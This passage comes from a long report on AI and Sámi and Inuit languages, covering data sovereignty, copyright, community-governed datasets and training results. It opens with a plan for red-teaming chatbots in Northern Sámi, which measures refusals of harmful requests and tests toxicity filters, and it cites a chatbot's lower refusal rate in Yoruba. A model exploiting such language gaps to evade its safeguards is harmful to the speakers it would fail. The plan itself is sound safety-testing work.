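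The refusal part would have 100 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones that resemble them, such as questions about slaughtering reindeer. Speakers would adapt half the harmful requests from an existing English test and write the other half themselves, including some that ask for insults about Sámi people. Every request would also have an English version. Graders would sort the answers into refusals, harmful help, harmless replies and unclear text. They would also note whether the chatbot had understood the request, as *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* recommends. In that study, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but some of its answers were harmless because it had misunderstood the request.

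To test toxicity filters, speakers would write 100 abusive and 100 harmless messages. The abusive ones should include inflected insults and hostility without slurs, and some of the harmless ones should quote abuse to criticise it. Three speakers would label each message, and the tester would run all the messages through several filters. Speakers don't have to read the filters' output, so testing another filter takes no more of their time.

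The factual part would have 100 questions with short answers, half on general topics such as medicine and half on Sámi life and institutions. Each answer would need a source that a second speaker has checked. Graders would mark the chatbots' answers as correct, wrong or "don't know".

The table gives rough estimates of the time needed. A trial run with 20 questions would show whether they are realistic.

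| Task | Items | Minutes per item | People per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and trial run | – | – | 4 | 20 |
| Writing requests, with English versions | 150 | 10 | 1 | 25 |
| Checking requests | 150 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Writing messages for the filters | 200 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Labelling messages | 200 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Writing factual questions, with sources | 100 | 18 | 1 | 30 |
| Checking factual questions | 100 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
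| Grading answers to requests | 450 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Grading factual answers | 300 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Settling disagreements | about 100 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | | | 160 |

Two of the four speakers would do most of the writing, about 50 hours each, and the other two would do most of the grading, about 30 hours each. The graders shouldn't know which chatbot wrote an answer. If they often disagree, the grading instructions are probably unclear. A model could grade the English answers, and the person checking a sample of its grades wouldn't need to speak Sámi.

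Each chatbot would answer each question once, because people have time to read only a fixed number of answers and new questions reveal more than repeated ones. The test could easily detect a 35-point gap in refusal rates, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a rate of 60 percent from one of 65. The 450 graded answers to requests would also show how accurate a model judge is in Northern Sámi. If it is accurate enough, a later, larger test could use one. That test could also add follow-up messages written in advance by speakers.

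Reading abuse of one's own people for hours is unpleasant, so graders should work in short sessions and be free to skip items. Testers should keep at least some questions unpublished, since developers could otherwise train on them. Testers should also agree beforehand with Sámi institutions on who owns the questions.

The same plan would suit Greenlandic, and staff should be easier to find because Greenland's institutions already employ many translators. The test would need Danish versions of the requests, as well as questions about Greenland's health service and laws. Skolt Sámi has only about 300 speakers, so even 160 hours of work may be too much to ask of them. But two speakers could each grade one chatbot's answers to 36 requests in a little over an hour. With that many requests, the margin of error would be 15 points, which is small enough to detect that a chatbot has almost stopped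 refusing.

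## What Sámi and Inuit institutions claim over training text

Sámi and Inuit institutions want a say in how AI developers use text in their languages. Copyright law mostly gives that say to individual authors and publishers, and it gives nobody a say over many official documents. The institutions' case is strongest for recordings, traditional stories and text that writers supplied under conditions, and weakest for parliamentary debates that anyone may read.

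Data sovereignty is a people's claim to decide how others collect and use data about them, their language and their culture. The term covers at least five separate claims, and a developer could satisfy one while ignoring the others.

### Consent, control, benefit, accuracy and refusal

Free, prior and informed consent means agreement given without pressure, before the act and with knowledge of what it involves. Storslett told a UN panel on AI in July 2026 that this consent must apply throughout an AI system's life (*Innlegg ved panelsamtale under FNs ekspertmekanisme for urfolks rettigheter (EMRIP)*). The Inuit Circumpolar Council (ICC), which represents Inuit from Alaska, Canada, Greenland and Russia, demanded such consent for any use of AI, according to the UN transcript of the panel. A developer would have to ask before collecting text, and perhaps again before using it to train a new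 kind of system.

Control concerns what happens to data after someone has agreed to its use. Muotka, the president of Norway's Sámi Parliament, made the strongest claim to it in July 2025, arguing in *Presideantta 1. sáhkavuorru EMRIP 18. sešuvnnas* that Sámi institutions must govern Sámi data and that indigenous peoples themselves must own their traditional knowledge, cultural expressions and data. A year later, Storslett asked for less, namely "real influence" over data about Sámi languages and culture, including what developers take from open sources. Influence could mean a seat on an advisory board, while ownership would include the power to stop a project. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025) records that a third member of the Parliament's leadership, Ole Henrik Bjorkmo Lifjell, wanted national laws to secure communities' control over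 the collection of language data.

Under the claim to benefit, the people who supply the text should gain from the product. Storslett wants the language models in Norway's national AI programme to serve Sámi communities. More text alone won't achieve this. Sjur Nørstebø Moshagen, who leads work on Sámi language technology in Tromsø, told the same 2025 forum that his group could make tools such as spellcheckers but couldn't install them properly in online office programs. He blamed ignorance or negligence by the platforms' owners, not bad intent.

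Accuracy is a separate matter from consent, because a developer could take text without asking and still pay speakers to check the result. Storslett is concerned that models trained on unrepresentative data will produce stereotypes or wrong health assessments.

Finally, Muotka claimed "the right to say no". For training text, this right is most useful before training starts, because a developer can leave a text out of the next model, but deleting the file doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from it.

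Several statements that people cite in debates about AI were made for other purposes. Muotka spoke mostly about statistics, such as the number of Sámi children in child welfare. She said that many Sámi distrust such data collection and that work on rules for Sámi data was at an early stage. The Saami Council's *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)*, adopted in 2024, covers research data that Sámi people helped to produce. It would apply to a linguist's recordings but not obviously to a newspaper's website.

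Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, Canada's national Inuit organisation, doesn't appear to have taken a public position on AI training text. Its *National Inuit Strategy on Research* (2018) calls for Inuit access, ownership and control over data and information, but the strategy concerns research, and iNFOnews reported that it has no means of enforcement.

The Inuit Circumpolar Council (ICC) makes broader claims, but they still need detail. In *ICC calls for Inuit data sovereignty and protection of traditional economies* (2025), its chair, Sara Olsvig, defined Inuit data governance as the right of Inuit to decide "what, how and why" data are collected and used. A year later, delegates unanimously adopted the *2026 Iqaluit Declaration*, which calls on states to recognise Inuit data sovereignty. The declaration mentions "new technologies" but not AI, and it leaves ICC to develop protocols for data, so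 it does not yet give developers any rules to follow.

ICC brought Greenland's example into the UN debate. An assistant professor of journalism at the University of Greenland delivered the organisation's statement at the AI panel and praised a local news outlet's translation tool, apparently Sermitsiaq's. The outlet used its own archive, so it got a useful product without having to hand the text to a foreign company. The statement represented ICC's position, not that of Greenland's government.

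### The UN Declaration, OCAP and CARE

The institutions base their claims on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The Declaration doesn't mention AI or training data. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, argues that articles 3–5, 15, 18–20, 23, 31–33, 38 and 42 imply a right to control data. At the 2026 panel, the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista also relied on article 13. The table lists the articles that matter most for text, with a possible application of each.

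| Article | Right | Possible application to training text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Self-determination | Deciding who may use a people's data |
| 13 | Reviving, using and passing on languages, oral traditions and literatures | Having a say in tools that change how people write |
| 18 and 19 | Taking part in decisions; states must seek consent before adopting laws that may affect a people | Being consulted on text-mining laws |
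| 31 | Controlling cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and the intellectual property in them | Stories, songs and literature |

Article 31 is the closest fit. It plainly covers a traditional story but is much harder to apply to a municipal notice in Northern Sámi about rubbish collection. The Expert Mechanism's definition of indigenous data would include the notice, since it covers language and any information that "may affect" indigenous peoples. Read literally, that definition would also include a Danish budget. The Expert Mechanism accepts in its study that the same rights can't apply to every kind of data.

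The Declaration isn't a treaty, and the Expert Mechanism can only give advice. It advises companies to recognise indigenous data sovereignty, including when they build generative AI, and states to hold AI producers accountable for violating intellectual property. Norway told the 2026 panel that AI governance must respect indigenous data sovereignty, and the European Union's *19th Session* (2026) statement supported consent and indigenous data governance, but neither statement created a duty for developers.

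OCAP, a set of principles from First Nations in Canada, is more practical. The letters stand for ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a community collectively owns its information, decides how others collect and use it, can see it wherever it is, and physically holds the files. Possession matters because a university with the only copy of recordings of elders could give them to a developer, even if it acknowledges that the community owns them, and the community might learn of this too late. Muotka named OCAP as an inspiration for Sámi rules.

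Some groups also choose servers based on the principle of possession. Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, a nonprofit that builds Inuktitut tools in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec, has called storing language data on outside servers part of "the next stages of colonization". LEARN Quebec (2025) reported that Heritage Lab hosted its data at the regional school board in Kuujjuaq. A year later, Up Here reported that it was at a Mohawk data centre in Kahnawake, near Montreal. Both arrangements keep the data off large technology companies' servers, but only Kuujjuaq is in Nunavik.

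The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. OCAP mainly covers who holds and governs data, while CARE also covers what the data is used for. A company that stored every file in Nunavik but sold the resulting tool at a price no one there could afford might satisfy OCAP's possession principle and still fail CARE's collective benefit principle.

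According to *Indigenous Data in Sápmi*, the Saami Council based its principles on CARE, and the Swedish Research Council included CARE in its 2024 guidance on good research practice. This gives CARE some force in universities, but companies that train on web text don't need the research council's approval. Arista told the UN panel that people disagree about what data sovereignty means, and that the North American standards are guidelines without the force of law.

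### What copyright and text-mining law allow

Text mining means copying and analysing large amounts of text with software. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine any text they can lawfully access, and the owners can't opt out. Companies may do the same unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these notices and to publish a summary of their training content.

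This reverses the order that free, prior and informed consent requires. By doing nothing, a Sámi association in Finland that has never heard of text mining has in effect allowed companies to mine its website. Publishers and developers have also disputed how much of chatbot training the exception covers.

Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law. Its parliament passed the current Copyright Act in 2018, a year before the directive, without a general exception for text mining. Unless an amendment adds one, a company that copies a protected Sámi novel for training needs permission or some other exception. The Sámi Act requires the government to consult the Sámi Parliament on laws that may directly affect Sámi interests, so the Sámi Parliament could ask for safeguards in any such amendment. But the Copyright Act doesn't protect laws, rulings or most other official documents, which make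 up much of the freely available Sámi text.

Canada had not added a text-mining exception to its copyright law by 2025, so a developer there has to argue that training is fair dealing, a rule that allows some copying for purposes such as research and education. Courts consider factors including the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of their articles. Greenland left the European Communities in 1985, so the EU directive doesn't apply there directly.

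The table compares the institutions' claims with what copyright law offers.

| Claim | Nearest equivalent in copyright law | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Permission to copy, which companies in the EU don't need unless the owner has objected | Author or publisher |
| Control | Conditions in a licence | Author or publisher |
| Benefit | A fee, if the owner can negotiate one | Author or publisher |
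| Accuracy | Almost none, though an author may object to a distorted version of a work | Author |
| Refusal | Refusing a licence, or opting out in the EU, except from research | Author or publisher |

None of the entries in the last column is a people. Copyright protects a particular text, not the words and grammar of a language, and usually ends 70 years after the author's death. It also tends to favor whoever wrote a story down. If a visiting scholar published an elder's stories in 1960, the scholar's heirs may hold the rights to the book, while the elder's family has none.

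### The case from South Sámi

The fullest argument against taking indigenous text from the web is *The Ethical Question* (2024), by Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues in Tromsø, who have spent years collecting such text with permission. The paper bases its argument on both quality and ownership, and uses South Sámi as its main example.

The quality argument is that a developer who collects enough English text can expect good text to outnumber bad, but this may not hold for South Sámi. Much South Sámi text was written by people who learned the language at school for a few hours a week, or was translated from Norwegian or Swedish. For example, "I have red trousers" should be *Mov leah rööpses måvhkah*, literally "mine are red trousers". Many people instead write *Manne åtnam rööpses måvhkah*, which uses a verb meaning "own", as a word-for-word translation from the majority language would. A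 model that learns the most frequent wording could make the second version look like the norm.

Spelling is also a problem. Wiechetek and colleagues cite a survey that found errors in 9 percent of South Sámi words. If those errors were spread at random, 85 percent of 20-word sentences would contain at least one. Yet the same paper reports that only 13.4 percent of sentences in a South Sámi collection contain a non-word. That count leaves out misspellings that produce a real word, but this can hardly explain the whole difference, so the two figures probably describe different kinds of text. Even the lower figure is far above the rate of under 1 percent that the paper estimates for English.

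Collecting more text won't solve this. Wiechetek and colleagues calculate that 700 speakers would have to write non-stop for ten years to produce enough text for a basic language model. To match the 2.7 billion words available for Icelandic, the smallest collection they knew to have supported a usable model, each speaker would have to write about 1,060 words every day. The estimate assumes a model trained mainly on one language. Work on Northern Sámi has since shown that continued pretraining needs far less text, but the model can still learn the wrong way to say "I have".

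The ownership argument is that few people write these languages well, so their texts are valuable to everyone who speaks the languages. A developer takes the texts without payment or credit, builds a tool that speakers can't modify, and sells it to those same speakers. The objection to selling is weaker for free chatbots, since some speakers pay nothing, but they still can't inspect or correct the tool.

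The complaints about quality and ownership need different remedies. Paying speakers to clean up scraped text would improve its quality but wouldn't address ownership. Even if every South Sámi writer agreed to training, much of the South Sámi text would still be bad. Wiechetek and colleagues therefore want both agreements with the owners and checks by speakers. They build rule-based language tools, so they have a professional interest in the limits of scraping, but also two decades of experience with the alternative.

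That alternative is SIKOR, the collection that UiT and Norway's Sámi Parliament have been building since at least 2006. The public part is mainly bureaucratic text. The closed part contains copyrighted works, and the collectors negotiated their use with publishers, newspapers, broadcasters and individual writers. Most writers agreed on the condition that their work would be used to develop tools and not published in full. The newspaper *Ávvir* donated every volume since 1996.

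The process was slow, but Wiechetek and colleagues report that it produced 35 million words of Northern Sámi, nearly three times as many as in the web crawl used for NorMistral-11B. A developer that only scrapes the web would miss much of this text, including most of the newspaper and book text. Asking the writers is therefore in a developer's interest, at least if it can accept their conditions.

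### Nunavut and Microsoft

The Government of Nunavut chose to supply text to Microsoft, which used it to add Inuktitut to its translation service in January 2021. Microsoft (2021) called the data "critical", and according to Up Here it consisted of public documents. The government and Microsoft have since added Inuktitut in Latin letters and Inuinnaqtun.

The argument for the project is that it is useful. Stéphane Cloutier, a director in the Nunavut government, told Microsoft that the tool can help protect the right of most government employees to work in Inuktitut. Up Here (2025) describes a man in Iqaluit who used it every day at work and an elderly Inuk in an Ottawa retirement home who could finally understand the street signs. Palluq-Cloutier, the language specialist who heard these stories, used the app to read a Quebec dentist's aftercare instructions in Inuktitut. Satisfied users are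 more likely to come forward, so the stories show that the tool can help but not how often it fails.

Microsoft presents the work as a model of consent. Its *Giving every language a voice* (2026) describes a "community-owned translation memory" (a store of matching sentences in two languages), community-approved text, and local people who reviewed the results. The company is now working with Nunavut on ways to adapt open language models to Inuktitut.

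Northerners who work in AI told *Up Here* that the same project had an obvious drawback, because the government had given its data to "Big Tech". Sarkisian's *AI-powered Inuktitut program is 'within reach'* reports that Kirt Ejesiak, who founded the Inuit company AingAI, wants governments to work with small indigenous firms rather than "blindly writing cheques" to companies such as Microsoft. His company has been collecting Inuktitut text and thousands of hours of audio at its own expense. He would gain from such a policy, but his argument about public spending doesn't depend on that. Radio Canada International's *Inuit innovators turn to AI to revitalize Inuktitut* reports that he also wants policies to protect indigenous intellectual property.

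The project handles consent much better than a web crawl does, because Nunavut's elected government agreed to it. That government represents all residents of the territory, most of whom are Inuit. A separate body, Nunavut Tunngavik, represents Inuit under the land claims agreement and leads policy on Inuit research and data, according to Arctic Focus' *Upholding Inuit data sovereignty in Nunavut*. Neither Microsoft's 2026 account nor Up Here mentions whether Nunavut Tunngavik also agreed.

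Control is the weakest part of Microsoft's account, which doesn't explain who legally owns the translation memory, or whether Nunavut could withdraw it or take the trained model to another company. Even if Nunavut owns the sentences, it may not own the model trained on them. Microsoft also says that its approach is open source and makes datasets available to "communities, researchers, and partners everywhere". If those datasets include Nunavut's sentences, anyone could train on them, and the community would have given up its right to refuse later users. The contract could answer most of these questions if the government published it.

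### The complaint from Nunavik

Inuit in Nunavik have a different regional government from Inuit in Nunavut, so Nunavut's agreement with Microsoft can't count as consent from Nunavik Inuit. In October 2026, Mehdi complained that communities "weren't given a choice" about having their language in AI systems. He told Baker that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in gibberish because it uses Inuit data taken without consent or consultation.

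That complaint combines the claims to consent and accuracy, which need different evidence. A chatbot that responds in Inuktitut must have learned from some Inuktitut text, and there is no sign that anyone asked the communities of Nunavik. But the text OpenAI used isn't publicly known, and it could have been the Nunavut Hansard rather than anything from Nunavik.

Lack of consent also can't by itself make a model produce gibberish, because the model learns the same thing from a sentence whether it was stolen or donated. But Mehdi is probably right that involving the communities would have led to a better model, since speakers could have pointed out bad text and supplied better examples, including some in Nunavik's own dialects.

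### Public text and individual authors

A developer could reply to all these claims that the text is public. Parliaments publish their debates so that anyone can use them, and nobody asks the Norwegian people for consent before training on Norwegian laws. A ban on learning from public Sámi documents would be hard to justify, and developers could easily get around it.

A text can be publicly readable without its writer having agreed to every use. Writers whose texts are in SIKOR, for instance, agreed to their use in developing language tools but not to full publication. Some material, such as old recordings of songs, was put online without the agreement of the people it came from. In a small language, each writer also accounts for a larger share of the available text. A novel of 100,000 words would be 5 percent of a South Sámi collection of two million words, but only 0.0004 percent of the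 28 billion Danish words in FineWeb2. A model's South Sámi might therefore noticeably resemble one person's writing, which is much less likely in Danish.

This supports different rules for different texts. For official documents, the institutions can reasonably ask for accuracy and benefit, but a veto seems excessive. A veto makes sense for recordings of elders, or for stories that a family doesn't tell outsiders, even if a copy is already online.

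Collective ownership can also conflict with individual authors' rights. A Sámi novelist may want every chatbot to learn from her books, and a Sámi institution may object. If the institution could stop her, she would have fewer rights than a Norwegian novelist. An institution could also license a collection against a writer's wishes.

The Expert Mechanism refers to both individual and collective consent, which suggests that one shouldn't replace the other. SIKOR's collectors, for example, had the Sámi Parliament's backing but still asked the writers for permission. For an ordinary novel, the author's permission should be enough. Collective consent is more appropriate for material that no single person created, such as a traditional story, and a novel that retells one may need both. Rules for Sámi data will have to address conflicts between the two kinds of consent, which Muotka's statement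 that ownership must rest with indigenous peoples doesn't cover.

### Who can give consent

Consent also requires someone with the authority to give it. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have a Sámi Parliament, and the Saami Council brings together Sámi organisations from these countries and Russia. For Inuktitut, a developer might ask the Government of Nunavut, Nunavut Tunngavik, Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami or an organisation in Nunavik. Cloutier and Ejesiak have very different views of the Microsoft project, and a developer could approach the body most likely to agree.

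The best reply to the objection that Sámi and Inuit disagree among themselves is that all peoples disagree about their laws, including Norwegians and Canadians, and this is not usually taken as a reason for foreign companies to decide for them. Elected institutions exist to settle such disputes. The Iqaluit Declaration states that the Inuit Circumpolar Council (ICC) represents all Inuit through its member organisations, and calls on governments to work with Inuit through their representative leaders.

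Majority decisions work better for the larger languages. Northern Sámi speakers far outnumber speakers of the other Sámi languages, so a majority could commit Skolt or South Sámi text to a project that most speakers of those languages oppose. Institutions could avoid this by letting each language community decide about its own text. Naming one office to receive requests would also help developers, who may not currently know whom to ask.

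### What refusing would cost

If the institutions refused to share good text, developers would still have the bad text. For example, if a third of a training set were machine-made and human writers withdrew half their text, the machine-made share would rise to half. The model would write worse, and people who speak only the small language would suffer most.

Sámi researchers share this concern. Sámi AI Lab considers it inevitable that health care and education will adopt AI and points out that existing tools already fail Sámi users. Its head, Lars Ailo Bongo, told the 2025 forum that European law gives data about Sámi people extra protection, but that developers need such data to find out whether a system works as well for Sámi people as for others. He suggested regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under adapted rules.

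Keeping text in a closed system limits what the system can do with it. Michael Sherbert, the Queen's University researcher, told Up Here that such a system can look up the Algonquin word for "beaver", *amik*, but can't use it in a sentence. Kevin Chan of Meta offered open models as a compromise at the 2025 forum, because a community can adapt one and own the result. The community would then control the adapted version, but not the text used to train the original.

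Few of the institutions propose withholding everything. Storslett wants Sámi to be part of Norway's models, and ICC praised a tool trained on Greenlandic news. For them, the right to refuse is a way to get better terms. Without it, a developer has no reason to offer credit, free access or paid checking in return for the text.

When an institution refuses to let developers train on its text, the effect on a model's safety is less clear than the effect on its fluency. Ordinary text teaches a model the language but does little to teach it to refuse harmful requests. To make a model safer in Northern Sámi, developers need harmful requests with suitable answers, labelled examples of abuse and checked medical advice. Very little of this exists on the web to scrape, so speakers would have to write it, and they are less likely to do so for a company that took their earlier work without asking.

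## How community-governed datasets work and what they could change

In a community-governed dataset, the language community or its institutions decide who may use the text, speech or test questions. This gives them control over material that nobody else has, such as newly written refusals and test questions, but very little over text already on the web. In Hausa, a West African language, training on a few thousand examples changed how a model refuses but did not make it safe, helpful and fluent at the same time.

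### Consent, deposit and access

A dataset starts with people agreeing to contribute, and the agreement has to be specific because uses change. Most writers whose texts are in SIKOR, the Tromsø text collection, agreed that developers could use their work for language tools. Many probably had spellcheckers in mind, and it is unclear whether their agreement covers commercial chatbots. A consent form could ask separately about search, spellcheckers, open models, commercial models and safety tests. It could also name who decides about uses nobody has thought of yet.

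The keeper of the dataset then stores the text with a record of its origin and conditions. The Tromsø research groups Divvun and Giellatekno do this in a shared system called GiellaLT, which keeps each original file unchanged, next to a converted copy for software and a file with details such as the title, author and year. These records help the keeper find every copy of a text, which it must do to honour a later withdrawal.

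The next decision is who gets access. According to GiellaLT's *Corpus repositories*, the groups separate texts they may redistribute from texts they may not, and only project employees can open the restricted ones. Finland's Language Bank has a middle level of access for one Northern Sámi collection. Kielipankki's *CLARIN RES end-user license +ID +PLAN +BY +NC +LOC +NORED +ND v2.2* requires users to identify themselves and present a plan, and forbids them to use the text commercially or pass it on. The rightholder is one named person, so a strict licence doesn't necessarily give a Sámi institution any say.

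A keeper can also withhold the data and offer only a service that uses it. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers such a service for Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand. For example, an outside program can send in a recording and get back a transcript without receiving the underlying data.

| Access | Who can use the text | What the keeper can still do later |
|---|---|---|
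| Open | Anyone | Stop offering it, but not recall copies |
| On application | Identified users with a plan | Refuse new users and pursue those who break the terms |
| Staff only | Project employees | End access and delete the files |
| Through a service | Nobody outside; users get only results | Block a user or shut down the service |

### The Tromsø collections

Giellatekno and Divvun's *SIKOR North Saami free corpus* (2015) has 8.9 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), about a quarter of the 35 million words of Northern Sámi the groups later reported for the whole collection. Their *SIKOR South Saami free corpus* has 646,273 tokens, about a fourteenth as many.

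The open Northern Sámi text has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone, including companies, copy and adapt it if they credit the source. The licence worked as intended when NorMistral-11B's developers used the open part of SIKOR, as *Small Languages, Big Models* describes. But the licence doesn't require developers to share the resulting model, let speakers correct it or give anything back. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) argues that open licences in general have failed to stop companies from using shared resources to train proprietary models that return nothing of value.

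*Indigenous rights in, over or to research?* (Trosterud, Wiechetek and Kappfjell, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the Tromsø policy. The groups follow the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, and they publish everything that copyright and privacy allow. They also follow CARE, the principles for indigenous data, by asking what will benefit the language community when they choose a topic or build a tool. If sharing would damage the community, CARE comes first and the data should stay closed.

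In practice, this leaves much of the judgement to the researchers. About half of them are indigenous and 85 percent speak Sámi, so they know the community well, but nobody elected them. The formal barriers to access are copyright and privacy, which wouldn't protect a traditional story whose copyright has expired. *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* (Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues, 2024) also finds that existing licences fall short of the CARE principles, but points out that translators, teachers and software companies have used the groups' openly licensed tools widely.

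Trosterud and colleagues think that the large technology companies have already taken the texts, so it makes more sense to evaluate the effects on the community and prevent harm. This argument is strong for text on public websites but much weaker for the closed part of SIKOR, which may include books that no crawler has found. It doesn't apply to refusals or test questions that nobody has written yet.

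### Sermitsiaq and Heritage Lab

A community can get a translation tool in return for good text, as the newspaper Sermitsiaq did with its Greenlandic translator, Nutserisoq. The Danish start-up MediaCatch approached the newspaper, which had 23,000 articles from 20 years in both Danish and Greenlandic. According to MediaCatch's *New Greenlandic-Danish Translation Tool Revolutionizes Communication Between Denmark and Greenland*, the company developed the algorithm and the website, while Sermitsiaq supplied the articles. The newspaper's editor, Masaana Egede, told Polar Journal that the first version was quite bad but the third astonished him.

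A non-profit fund owns Sermitsiaq and offers the tool only to subscribers, so the income supports journalism in Greenland. The number of digital subscribers has more than doubled since the tool came out. All four of the newspaper's translators kept their jobs and now correct rough translations instead of translating from scratch.

The newspaper Sermitsiaq can decide who uses Nutserisoq, but it can't stop a crawler from copying articles that are openly online. Only subscribers benefit from the tool. Sermitsiaq isn't an elected body, so its decision to share the text doesn't amount to consent from Greenlanders in general. Polar Journal doesn't report whether the writers and translators of the articles had a say. The tool is closed and has no published quality scores, which makes it hard to compare with a commercial chatbot.

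Heritage Lab in Nunavik involves speakers more directly. It has an indigenous-majority board and made its Inuktitut translator with community members to ensure accuracy, according to Baker. The Arctic Inspiration Prize's *Ai! Inuktitut Preservation Project* describes how Heritage Lab trains young Inuit and is adding dialect support, text generation and a tool for collecting stories and local history. Heritage Lab controls its own data, so it can refuse a company that asks for it.

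LEARN Quebec's *The Hello Kwey Podcast* (2025) reports that the translation tool reached over 70 percent accuracy in both of Nunavik's dialects in two weeks, with no budget. The figure comes from Heritage Lab and means little without the test sentences and the definition of a correct translation. If 70 percent means seven sentences in ten were right, the tool could help a human translator but would be dangerous for medical instructions. Controlling the server also has no effect on the Inuktitut that ChatGPT has already learned.

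### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote its own licences because it feared that opening its data would let others colonise Māori again, this time digitally. The licences are based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) and treat data as something a *kaitiaki* (guardian) looks after rather than something an owner sells. Access depends on *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols) and on whether the user's intentions fit them.

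Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* applies to Kaituhi, a service with speech recognition. People who upload data remain its guardians and can decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its tools. Nobody may use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. In Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, Te Hiku Media instead becomes guardian of all the recordings that users share. It may train its own models on them, but only for purposes that fit the licence and support the language. A Sámi institution would also have to decide whether each contributor or the institution itself should be the guardian.

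The licence for the Papa Reo service, which Rongo and Kaituhi both use, covers the data, the models trained on them and the tools made from those models. This is an advantage because a developer under a text-only licence could delete the text and keep the model. The licence also bans surveillance and tracking (Kukutai, 2024).

Te Hiku can enforce these rules against its users by cutting off their access, but they are much harder to enforce against a company that never accepted them and collected Māori recordings elsewhere. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that it was "concerning" to see an outside organisation roll out a speech model using Māori. A judge might also struggle to decide whether someone's intentions fit *tikanga*, and no court appears to have ruled on the licence.

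Sámi and Inuit institutions would need Te Hiku's approval to use its Kaitiakitanga licence. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a New Zealand government laboratory that got this approval and made the licence its default for cultural content. The laboratory puts the licence wording inside each image, report or video so that it doesn't get lost. That helps honest users, though a crawler that extracts only the main text could still drop the notice. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to a guide for writing a similar licence. Te Hiku gives priority to requests from indigenous communities, so a Sámi or Inuit institution that asks for advice has a good chance of getting an answer.

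### Why withdrawal is hard after training

A dataset's keeper can delete a file, but a model trained on that file doesn't contain it in any one place. Each adjustment during training depends on all the earlier ones.

Suppose a model consisted of a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. The first example is 10, so the number moves to 5. The second is 4, so it moves to 4.5. If the first contributor withdraws, a developer might try to subtract the 5 that the first example added, which would leave −0.5. But a model trained only on the second example would have ended at 2. To get 2, the developer has to train again without the withdrawn example. Retraining a full-sized chatbot to remove one novel would be extremely expensive.

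Developers can instead train the model further so that it stops reproducing the novel. This may be enough to prevent copying, but it doesn't prove that the novel no longer influences the model. A different prompt may still get the model to reproduce parts of it.

Withdrawal is much easier if the developer plans for it. One method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. If the community's text is used only to train the adapter, the developer can delete the adapter and get the original model back exactly. If one contributor withdraws, the developer only has to retrain the adapter.

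Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, a Microsoft study, use another method that a developer could reverse. They train a separate copy of a model on a language and then combine it with the chatbot version:

combined model = base + α × (chatbot − base) + β × (language copy − base)

α and β set how much each part contributes. If β is zero, the language copy has no effect. Neither method helps if the base model already learned the text from the web or if the developer has released the finished model for download.

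A realistic withdrawal clause would therefore set deadlines. For example, it could require the developer to delete the file within 30 days, retrain any adapter within six months and leave the text out of all later models. The safest option for restricted material is to keep it out of training and let the chatbot search it when needed, because deleting it from a search collection takes effect at once.

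### Text and example answers

Zamir and colleagues provide the best evidence on how additional text affects a model's language ability. They further trained the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on Chichewa, a language of Malawi. The table shows the model's average score on Chichewa tests out of 100.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra text | 39.95 |
| Chichewa web text | 48.77 |
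| The same text, rewritten by a language model | 49.44 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English text | 49.60 |
| The above plus English text translated into Chichewa | 51.82 |

Including Chichewa text in training made by far the largest difference, while cleaning that text added less than a point. The small gain from cleaning may not count against having speakers check training text, because a language model did the cleaning and may have missed errors that a speaker would notice. Most of the tests were also machine translations, so a model may score higher on them by learning machine-translated Chichewa.

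Training on more text may also make answers more truthful. On a translated test of common falsehoods, the four-billion-parameter chatbots were still wrong most of the time, but they scored 36.1 percent in Chichewa and 42.6 percent in Māori, compared with 28.8 and 36.2 percent for ordinary Gemma.

The full Chichewa mixture had about 433 million tokens, a third of them from real Chichewa text. At four tokens per word, SIKOR's 35 million words of Northern Sámi would come to 140 million tokens, nearly as many as the real Chichewa text. Northern Sámi could plausibly see similar gains if developers got access to the closed part of SIKOR.

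Zamir and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a chatbot on Inuktitut, which has under five million words in the cleaned web collection they used. They instead trained a translator, partly on matching sentences from sources such as bilingual news articles and children's books. It scored about four BLEU points higher than a commercial system. Translating questions into English for a chatbot and translating the answers back raised accuracy by about 14 percent over asking directly in Inuktitut. Good translated text may therefore help users more in the short term than trying to train a chatbot on Inuktitut.

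Speakers would also need to write example answers for instruction training. *LLiMba* (2026) describes a small model for Sardinian, a Romance language of Italy, trained on 13,127 instruction examples, most of them machine translations. The developers repeated a more trusted group of examples five times to give it more weight.

Suppose a Sámi dataset had 500 examples written by speakers and 12,500 machine translations. Repeating the speakers' examples five times would raise their share of the dataset from 4 to 17 percent. Repeating them too often may lead the model to copy the speakers' favourite phrases.

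### Refusals and preference ratings

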